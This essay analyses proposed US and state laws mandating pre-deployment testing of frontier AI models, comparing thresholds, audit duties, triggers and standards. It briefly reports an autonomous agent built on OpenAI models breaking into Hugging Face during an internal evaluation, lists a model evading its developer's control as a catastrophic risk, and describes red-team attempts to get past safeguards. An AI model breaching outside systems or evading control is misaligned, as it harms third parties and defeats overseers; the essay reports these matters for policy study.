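# Light-touch pre-deployment testing mandates for frontier AI: can they be enforced without heavy regulation?

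## What a light-touch testing mandate is, and where the law stands

A pre-deployment testing mandate is a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them for severe dangers before release. The mandate is light-touch if it applies to few companies, covers few dangers and doesn't require government approval for ordinary releases. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind. It has voluntary testing agreements between the government and the larger developers, laws in three states that rely mainly on disclosure, and several bills awaiting the Congress that begins in January 2027. Much of the debate over those bills is about whether such a light mandate can be enforced against a company that doesn't want to comply, or whether enforcement would eventually require the licensing system that supporters of a light touch want to avoid.

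### Models, tests and audits

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Lawmakers mostly identify these models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the California statute defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data, for general output and a wide range of tasks, with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) counts towards the total. The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same figure.

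The FRONTIER Act also covers few dangers. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon beyond what is publicly available; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Bias, copyright and most consumer harms fall outside the definition.

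Testers assess such dangers with two kinds of evaluation. In a capability evaluation, they measure what the model can do, or can help a person do. They might ask it to find and exploit a software flaw, and score how far it gets. They usually want a version without refusals or filters, because a model that declines a request may still be able to carry it out. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to get past the protections on the version users will get, for instance by disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one. Testers need both results to judge the risk, because a model with dangerous abilities may be fit for release if its safeguards hold, and weak safeguards matter little if the model can do little harm. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, does both kinds of evaluation. According to *Pre-Deployment AI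 Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026), its reviews include attempts to bypass safety systems, and CAISI reports that its earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched.

In an audit, the auditor reads a developer's records and questions its staff to find out whether it followed the law and its own frontier AI framework, the written rules by which it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to pay for such an audit every year. The very largest would also need a separate assessment of whether the framework is any good. The distinction matters because a developer that follows an undemanding framework will pass the audit.

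A duty to test before public release can also come too late, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it internally. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation and involved an unreleased model, according to earlier reporting recounted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Several of the bills now in circulation therefore also cover internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside its own company.

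### Four designs

Legislators and companies have put forward four main designs. From the lightest to the strictest, they are:

| Design | Leading example | Who tests | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing with publication | California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer decides, and publishes a report |
| Government testing without a veto | OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | CAISI | The developer may still release |
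| Licensed verification with an emergency stop | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | The developer, with checks by a licensed private body | Recommended corrections; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |
| Approval before release | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 | A federal programme | No release |

SB 53 is the only one of the four examples in force. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, having vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, the year before. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, says the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents and respect wider protections for whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) uses its title as the name for this approach. Companies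 hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies some power to check the claims. The argument for starting this way is that regulators do not yet know enough to prescribe good tests and will learn from the disclosures. The drawback is that developers choose their own tests and can write rules they are unlikely to break.

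OpenAI's blueprint would require CAISI, rather than a tester the developer chooses, to evaluate each covered model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, so it would have little force if the agency were understaffed. That seems right, though a test without a veto is still useful. A government that knows what a model can do can warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, and a developer that released a model despite a bad result would have a harder time defending itself in court if harm followed. The Institute also regards liability for severe harms as the scheme's backstop.

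The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have the federal government license private independent verification organisations (IVOs) rather than AI models. The very largest developers would have to retain an IVO to judge whether their risk controls are adequate and recommend corrections. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is only loosely a "pre-deployment testing mandate". Before or at release, the developer would have to publish a report on the new model, including the results of any risk assessments it carried out under its own framework. The IVO would have to report at least once every six months, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a substantial modification, but a model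 could still reach the public months before the IVO next reports on its developer.

Approval before release works like drug licensing, where a company may not sell a product until it has shown that the product meets a safety standard. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a bill of this kind by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, under which the Department of Energy would run the testing. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act would go further, requiring AI companies to hold a charter to operate at all and to get federal approval for high-risk systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Jayapal has published a framework but has not yet introduced a bill.

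These designs differ most when the government does nothing. Under an approval system, a slow or understaffed agency keeps the model off the market, whereas under OpenAI's blueprint the model can be released anyway. Some recent proposals fall between the two. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations, but the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The bill is therefore close to licensing unless the agency is late, in which case it is close to OpenAI's blueprint. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, would have the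 Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

### What would make a duty enforceable, and what would make it light

A duty is enforceable if and only if it is definite, someone can notice a breach, an institution has both the power and the means to act, and the consequences of a breach outweigh the gain from it.

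The FRONTIER Act contains good examples of both definite and indefinite duties. A clerk can check whether a company published its report by the day of release. It is harder to judge whether the company achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Two honest and competent assessors could study the same model and disagree, and a court would find it hard to punish a company for siding with one of them.

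Breaches of the most important duties are even harder to notice. Anyone can see that a report is missing, but a careless test, or one in which the testers made little effort to draw out the model's abilities, may produce a report that looks just like one from a good test. Telling them apart requires access to the records, the staff and often the model itself.

The legal power to enforce a testing mandate and the technical means to do so can easily end up in different bodies. CAISI has technical staff but no power to compel anyone, while a prosecutor could have a broad statute but no engineers. Private testers could add capacity, although MeriTalk reports that Gottheimer thinks they lack both the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews.

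The duty deters a company that cares only about money only if the penalty for a breach, *F*, multiplied by the probability of having to pay it, *p*, is greater than the gain from the breach, *G*. In a race between developers, *G* may be a few weeks' lead over a rival, and *p* depends on how well someone can detect the breach, so a large fine alone doesn't show that the duty will deter breaches.

A testing mandate imposes several burdens, which fall on different people. Developers have to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers. Delay worries the industry most, and Carvao quotes IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who wants reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks". Outside testers could also leak secrets, so the FRONTIER Act's audit provisions let the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read material on its premises. This protects the secrets but weakens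 the audit somewhat. Rules that a large company can absorb may keep a new one out of the market, so the bill reserves its heaviest duties for the largest firms. The agency also needs staff, computing and secure facilities, which taxpayers or developers have to pay for.

A testing mandate can be both enforceable and light. A filing deadline, for example, is definite and costs companies little to meet. Carvao considers government review dangerous when it lacks statutory limits, clear standards, appeal rights, timelines and protection from political interference. Most of these defects also make a duty indefinite, so a legislature that fixed them would help both the enforcer and the company. Enforceability and lightness do conflict when the law needs someone to judge the quality of a test, because that takes access, time and expert labour.

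The burden of a testing mandate should also be compared with what the government might do without one. In June 2026, without any frontier AI statute, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. The Institute for Law & AI has criticised this kind of improvised intervention as heavy-handed, based on doubtful legal authority, and lacking due process for the company. A statute with clear limits could be less burdensome than such interventions.

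### The legal position in December 2026

Testing remains voluntary at the federal level. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before and after release. Carvao reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to build a framework that lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits.

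On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely concerned with measures such as internal and external safety auditors, though it leaves open the possibility of later regulation. The accord gives officials no new powers. A company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and a quarrel with the White House, which may deter some firms, but the accord creates no legal deterrent.

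The states have gone further. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. California has since passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. On 18 November, Governor Newsom released recommendations that go well beyond self-testing. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards, companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The legislature has yet to act on these proposals.

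In Congress, the FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June and then split into 11 bills to suit the committees. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar held separate talks. On the day of the accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that both senators considered the talks at a standstill.

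The election of 3 November changed who will write the next bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster and the two-thirds of each house needed to override a veto. A testing mandate will therefore need some Republican votes to pass, and many more if the president, who has encouraged the industry to police itself, vetoes it.

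More proposals have followed. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Maloy's statement adds an outside check on the companies' work. The sponsors are still taking advice on the text. (Senator Mark Warner has used the same short title for a different proposal.) Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan that includes independent safety testing, with government authority to block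 models deemed unsafe, and risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. His plan is heavier than the blueprint OpenAI offered in June, at least on the power to block models.

The most persistent disagreement is over whether federal law should displace state law, known as preemption. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that the changes Trahan outlined in a 19 November summary would displace only weaker state laws and keep those that protect more. The Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline also treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's October draft would override certain state laws, including California's. On 4 December the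 Associated Press reported that Congress had not agreed on preemption and had no clear consensus on which core ideas could survive into a final bill. H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Trahan will have to reintroduce it. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by the start of December, and Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may go ahead without him.

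## Which companies, models and releases must be tested

The burden of a testing mandate depends on how many companies it covers and how often each must test. Suppose a law covers five developers, and each releases one new model and makes ten notable changes to existing models a year. The law would require five tests a year if it applied only to new models, and 55 if it also applied to every notable change. Legislators can keep the number down with a high threshold for companies or a narrow trigger for tests, but either will allow some dangerous models to be released untested.

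American legislators have relied mostly on high thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Narrow bills are also easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, international and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

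### What the thresholds measure

Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will use before it begins, so they can tell whether a law with a computing threshold will apply. Officials can check the figure against the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. However, two models trained with the same amount of computing can differ greatly in what they can do. In its June *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

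Other legislators have set thresholds by the cost of computing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. That was the text before the governor signed it, and is not the current law. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security power to order shutdowns, also uses $100 million, at US cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, the same training run costs less and eventually falls below the threshold.

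Revenue shows whether a company can afford to comply and, very roughly, how widely people use its products, but it is a poor guide to danger. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu's bill covers an operator offering a system to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. That may be reasonable for a power to shut down established systems, but a mandate to test models before release could never apply to a new model under the same rule, because the model would not have earned anything yet.

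Development spending is a better sign than revenue that a company is working at the frontier, because it comes before any sales. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation. The law is meant to address capability, but measuring a model's capability requires testing it.

| Law or proposal | Threshold for the model | Threshold for the company |
|---|---|---|
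| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | None for basic duties; over $500 million in annual revenue for the large tier |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over 36 months |
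| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ operations | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue **or** over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act lists Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as closely related statutes that the bill's preemption clause targets. Anthropic's draft bill grew out of the company's framework, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so the draft's thresholds are probably similar to the framework's.

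### Three companies under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has a basic tier for every developer past the computing threshold, and large and very large tiers that each add further duties. Alder, Birch and Cedar are invented companies that have all passed the threshold. Over the past 36 months, Alder has earned $40 million and spent $3 billion on AI development, Birch has earned $2 billion and spent $15 billion, and Cedar has earned $20 billion and spent $30 billion.

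| Company | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Basic | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Birch | Large | Alder's duties, plus a published framework that it must follow, an annual outside audit, registration, and regular summaries to the Commerce Department of the risks from internal use |
| Cedar | Very large | Birch's duties, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

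Alder has spent three times the minimum for the large tier, but it falls outside that tier because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, and Alder's revenue is $10 million short. Birch avoids the IVO for the same reason, with $15 billion in spending but less than $5 billion in revenue.

Only large developers have to write a framework, and a developer's report on a new model only has to cover assessments made under its framework. Alder doesn't have to write one, so it could truthfully report that it had carried out no assessments. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would therefore let a company with $3 billion to spend release a frontier model without testing it for catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still issue an emergency order against the model, but it would have no required assessment from which to learn of the danger.

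The revenue test is presumably meant to protect young companies that are living on investors' money. Alder might not escape for long, since developers' status is recalculated on the first day of each month. Once the law had been in force for a year, a company that crossed both thresholds would have 90 days to publish its framework, get its first audit and register. But a laboratory with no interest in selling anything could stay in the basic tier indefinitely.

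The "or" in Anthropic's framework would close most of this gap. The framework applies to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year, which is exactly Alder's average, so it would cover Alder in any year of above-average spending. The New York bill would almost certainly have covered Alder as well, because a company can hardly spend $3 billion on frontier AI without spending $100 million on computing. SB 53 would leave Alder outside its large tier because of its revenue test. An "or" seems better for the FRONTIER Act too. It would put Alder in the large tier and Birch in the very large one, and a company that can raise billions for development can pay for an audit. It would add few companies, since they would all still have to pass the computing threshold.

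The bill adds the revenue and spending of a developer's affiliates to its own, so that a large company can't escape the bill by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But it defines an affiliate as an entity that controls, or is controlled by, another entity "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly, which is the most obvious case. A court might well read it more broadly, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

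### When a change calls for a new test

Under the FRONTIER Act, deploying a new or substantially modified model triggers the duty to report. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish its report before it could show the model to outside testers. But a company might be tempted to describe an early commercial release as an evaluation to qualify for the exception.

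The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk, such as releasing the model's weights, enabling a new fine-tuning capability or adding a new feature. Anthropic's framework would instead require a developer to publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and their results, when it releases a model for general access that is materially more capable in a covered risk area than any it has released before. The developer would also have to publish one when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of comparable or greater capability.

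Suppose Cedar finishes training a model in January, and its engineers start using it to write code. No third party has access, so Cedar hasn't deployed the model and doesn't have to publish a report. In March it starts selling access. Because the model is new, Cedar must publish its report by the day of release. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer's bill would also require Cedar to give the National Security Agency access before the release, and again before deploying any substantially modified version.

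In May, Cedar trains the model further on biology papers and gives customers the new version. A new test seems sensible because the extra training may have taught the model something dangerous, but this is the case where the FRONTIER Act is least clear. Its definition is about changes in how a model is deployed, whereas further training changes the model itself. The May version might count as a "new" model, but the bill doesn't define "new". Under Anthropic's framework, Cedar would have to produce a system card if the model had become materially better at, say, helping someone make a biological weapon. The FRONTIER Act would be clearer if Cedar had let customers fine-tune the model, because customer fine-tuning is one of the bill's examples.

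In July, Cedar gives the model a tool for running programs on a user's computer. Cedar only has to report a new feature if it makes a new risk assessment necessary. This definition is circular, because a developer has to reassess the risk when it has made a change that requires it to reassess the risk. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to write criteria, while each large developer has to explain in its framework how it decides. Until the criteria exist, Cedar largely decides for itself whether it has to report the tool.

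In September, Cedar loosens a filter that blocks questions about viruses, because too many biology students have complained. The model's abilities haven't changed, but its earlier safeguard evaluation no longer describes what customers can get from it. A weaker filter is arguably a significant change in how the model is deployed, although it isn't one of the FRONTIER Act's examples. Anthropic's trigger fits better because it explicitly mentions weaker safeguards. But it still depends on "deploying" a model, so Cedar might argue that it only changed a setting on one already in use.

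The Commerce Department could settle most of these cases by listing the changes that always count, including further training above a certain amount and any weakening of protections against the covered dangers. It could limit the work by requiring only the tests that the change affects. After the July change, Cedar would need to test what the model can do with the new tool. After the September change, it would need to test how easily people can get past the new filter, but not repeat the capability tests.

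### Models in use before release

Cedar's engineers used the model for two months before anyone outside the company could. The FRONTIER Act covers this period more thoroughly than most of the alternatives. A large developer's framework must explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally, which implies some review beforehand. The company must also send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. For Cedar, the IVO's assessment would also cover internal use. None of this would apply to Alder, which would only have to report incidents.

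SB 53 also requires large developers to cover internal use in their frameworks. Anthropic's proposed risk reports, due every six months, would have to include any internal model that is substantially riskier than the developer's public models. These are mostly periodic reports, so a company could finish training a model and use it for weeks or months before the next one is due. California's stricter SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity and the ability to shut a model down in place before they began training it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. SB 53 dropped those requirements.

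A duty to test before release wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but his bill probably wouldn't have covered it. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems that a company offers to third parties, whereas the breach involved an unreleased model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the breach would probably count as a loss of control, which a developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

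A testing mandate could even make such accidents more likely, since testers would more often ask powerful models to attack computer systems. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the act, responded to the breach by seeking new language on containment. Containment means keeping a model within the computers and networks its developer has set aside for it. A mandate that requires dangerous tests should probably also require developers to run them in well-isolated systems.

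### Open-weight models

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. The case for testing before release is strongest for these models because the developer can't recall the copies, and users can train away the model's refusals or run it without the filters that protected the hosted version. A safeguard evaluation of the hosted version is therefore weak evidence of how safe the weights are to publish. So it makes sense for the FRONTIER Act to treat the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, even if the model has been on sale for months.

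The revenue tests work badly for these models because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them, however many people use them. If Alder published its weights, it could have millions of users and still have only the basic duties.

It is also unclear who would be responsible for altered copies. Suppose a small company downloads Cedar's model and uses a little computing to train it to be better at cyberattacks. Since fine-tuning counts towards the total, the altered model seems to be past the computing threshold. But a frontier developer is an entity that has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, and the small company did only a tiny part of the training. If that part is enough to make it a frontier developer, anyone who fine-tunes a large open model and shares the result must publish a report, and if it isn't, nobody has to assess the altered model.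 Congress could avoid both outcomes by covering only those who add a substantial share of the original computing, though some dangerous alterations that take little computing would still not be covered.

Foreign developers of open-weight models may ignore American law. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would instead restrict government buyers and users, according to MeriTalk. It would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. It would not restrict private users who download the same models.

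### Cheaper training and a threshold that can only rise

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that requirement every year. After two years it takes exactly 10²⁶ operations, which is no longer above the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Anthropic's lower threshold would still cover it for a little over three more years. The actual rate may be faster or slower, but any steady improvement will eventually bring the ability below a fixed threshold.

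Developers can also stay below the computing threshold through distillation, or training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability while using far less computing, and the FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't clearly count the computing that went into the larger model. Elsewhere in the bill, an emergency order against a model would also cover later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, unless the order provides otherwise. A similar rule in the definition would cover distilled models before an emergency.

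The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. It would also have to account for improvements in algorithms and hardware. The ban on lowering thresholds is rather strange, because such improvements are usually a reason to lower the computing threshold. If officials found that models trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations had become dangerous, they would need Congress to pass a new law to cover them.

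The restriction is meant to assure small developers that the agency won't gradually extend the mandate to them, which is one of the main fears about light-touch regulation. California offers a similar but more flexible assurance. Its Department of Technology can recommend broadening or narrowing definitions such as "frontier model", but only the legislature can adopt the changes. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

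A better compromise for the FRONTIER Act would let the department lower the computing threshold, but set a minimum below which it couldn't lower the revenue and spending thresholds. The heavier duties would fall only on large companies, which couldn't avoid them by building more efficient models. A small company with a cheap and dangerous model would remain outside the upper tiers, a problem that no threshold based on company size can solve.

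### Using capability as the trigger

The duty could instead depend on what a model can do. A capability threshold would cover a dangerous model even if it was cheap to train, and exempt a huge model that proved harmless. It also wouldn't need revising every time training methods improved. Anthropic suggests that such a threshold may make sense as the computing needed for dangerous models falls, but doesn't propose one for now.

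The objection to basing the requirement on a model's capabilities is that a developer only learns what a model can do by testing it, so it would have to run the test to find out whether the law required it. The developer couldn't plan for compliance before training, and an agency would struggle to prove that an untested model should have been tested. The rule could also discourage careful testing, since a company that looked hard for dangerous abilities might bring itself under the law, while a careless rival could honestly say it had found none.

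Congress could avoid much of this problem by using both computing and capability to decide which models need a full evaluation. Every developer above a fairly low computing threshold would run a short set of screening tests, and only models that scored high would need the full evaluation. The screening would have to be mandatory and reasonably standard, or companies would have an incentive to do it badly. More companies would bear a small cost, but the large cost would fall mainly on developers of the models most likely to be dangerous. This approach is harder to defend if the screening is unreliable, because a dangerous model could score low and skip the full evaluation.

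A developer can also use a model it has already tested as the baseline for the next, as Anthropic's system-card trigger does, but the choice of baseline matters. Suppose Cedar releases ten versions, each slightly better at cyberattacks than the last, and no single step is large enough to be material. If Cedar compares each version with the one before, it may never have to produce a new system card, even though the tenth version is far more dangerous than the first. The six-monthly risk reports should eventually reveal the change, but by then customers may have had the model for months. Comparing each version with the last fully evaluated one would catch the accumulated change before release.

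## What must be tested and who writes the standard

A company required to test a model needs to know what counts as an adequate test. California lets each large developer write its own rules and holds it to them. The European Union has a code of practice with steps for developers to follow, and the FRONTIER Act would have an agency set some minimum requirements. China sets a score that the model must reach. These approaches differ in how easily an official can recognise a breach and how quickly the standard can change when the models do.

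### Holding a developer to its own framework

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set these thresholds or specify which tests the developer should run.

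Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. A smaller developer's report is little more than a product description, with a contact address, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved.

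A breach is easiest to prove when the developer has promised something specific. Suppose Cedar, the largest of the three invented companies, promises that two outside teams will each spend four weeks trying to get any new model to give instructions for making a virus. If it hires one team for one week, it has broken the law, and an official could prove it with little more than the contract. If Cedar had promised "appropriate expert testing", the same week of work would probably comply. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise Cedar to promise as little as possible. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes in implementing the law, and much of the law's force depends on that choice.

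The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest report of a poor test is therefore lawful unless the developer promised a better test in the framework.

A developer's own framework can change faster than any other kind of standard, because the developer can rewrite it at any time. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. It can therefore adopt a better test as soon as one exists, but it can also relax a threshold that has become inconvenient. Cedar could discover that a model exceeds its danger threshold, raise the threshold on 1 March, release the model on 2 March and publish the change on 31 March. Cedar would have to defend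 the change in public, but the framework rules don't forbid this. California could close the gap by requiring developers to publish any weakening of their frameworks some weeks before relying on it.

### Prescribing the steps

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary tool to help them comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires signatories to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They must identify the risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the signatory must add protections and assess the model again.

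ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A signatory to the code must write scenarios showing how each risk it identifies could lead to real-world harm.

The Code is fairly demanding about how testers work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out as much of a model's ability as possible. Testers can give the model better tools, more computing time, further training or better prompts, and their effort must match what a plausible misuser could manage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that the Code also calls for independent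 outside evaluators, except for models already shown to be comparably safe and companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

A signatory falls short of the Code if it skips a step or does one badly, for example by never testing for cyber offence, or by testing the model without the software tools that any competent hacker would give it. An expert can often spot such failures in a detailed test report. But the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can complete every step and still accept a risk that others would reject. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template that companies can adapt. Its example of an unacceptable cyber risk is a model that can carry out attacks of the scale and sophistication associated with nation states, without human help and at a cost no higher than that of human experts. The Code doesn't prescribe any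 particular wording. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained no key performance indicators, and the drafters told companies not to expect any in the final version.

A provider that falls short of the Code doesn't automatically breach the Act, because it can show that it complies by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to request information, gain access to models and recall them. It can therefore check an alternative method, but it first has to decide whether the method is as good as the Code's.

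The Code took nine months to draft. Its chairs recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency changes only in very rare cases. Between reviews, the phrase "state of the art" helps keep the Code current, because a method that was good enough in 2025 can become inadequate once better methods are in general use. But a company and a regulator may disagree about when that happened.

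The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines the Californian and European approaches. Large developers would write their own frameworks, but the Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for those frameworks and for the assessments that IVOs carry out. These regulations could turn Cedar's vague promise into a definite duty, for example by requiring every framework to state how many testers will work on a model, what qualifications they need and how long they will have.

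The department would have to make these rules through notice and comment, in which it publishes a proposed rule, invites anyone to comment, considers the comments and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The rule usually takes effect at least 30 days later, and a company can challenge it in court if, for example, the department ignored a serious objection. If officials spent 60 of the 180 days on drafting and gave the public another 60 to comment, they would have 60 left to read the comments, revise the rule and answer the main criticisms, which is a tight schedule for a subject on which experts disagree.

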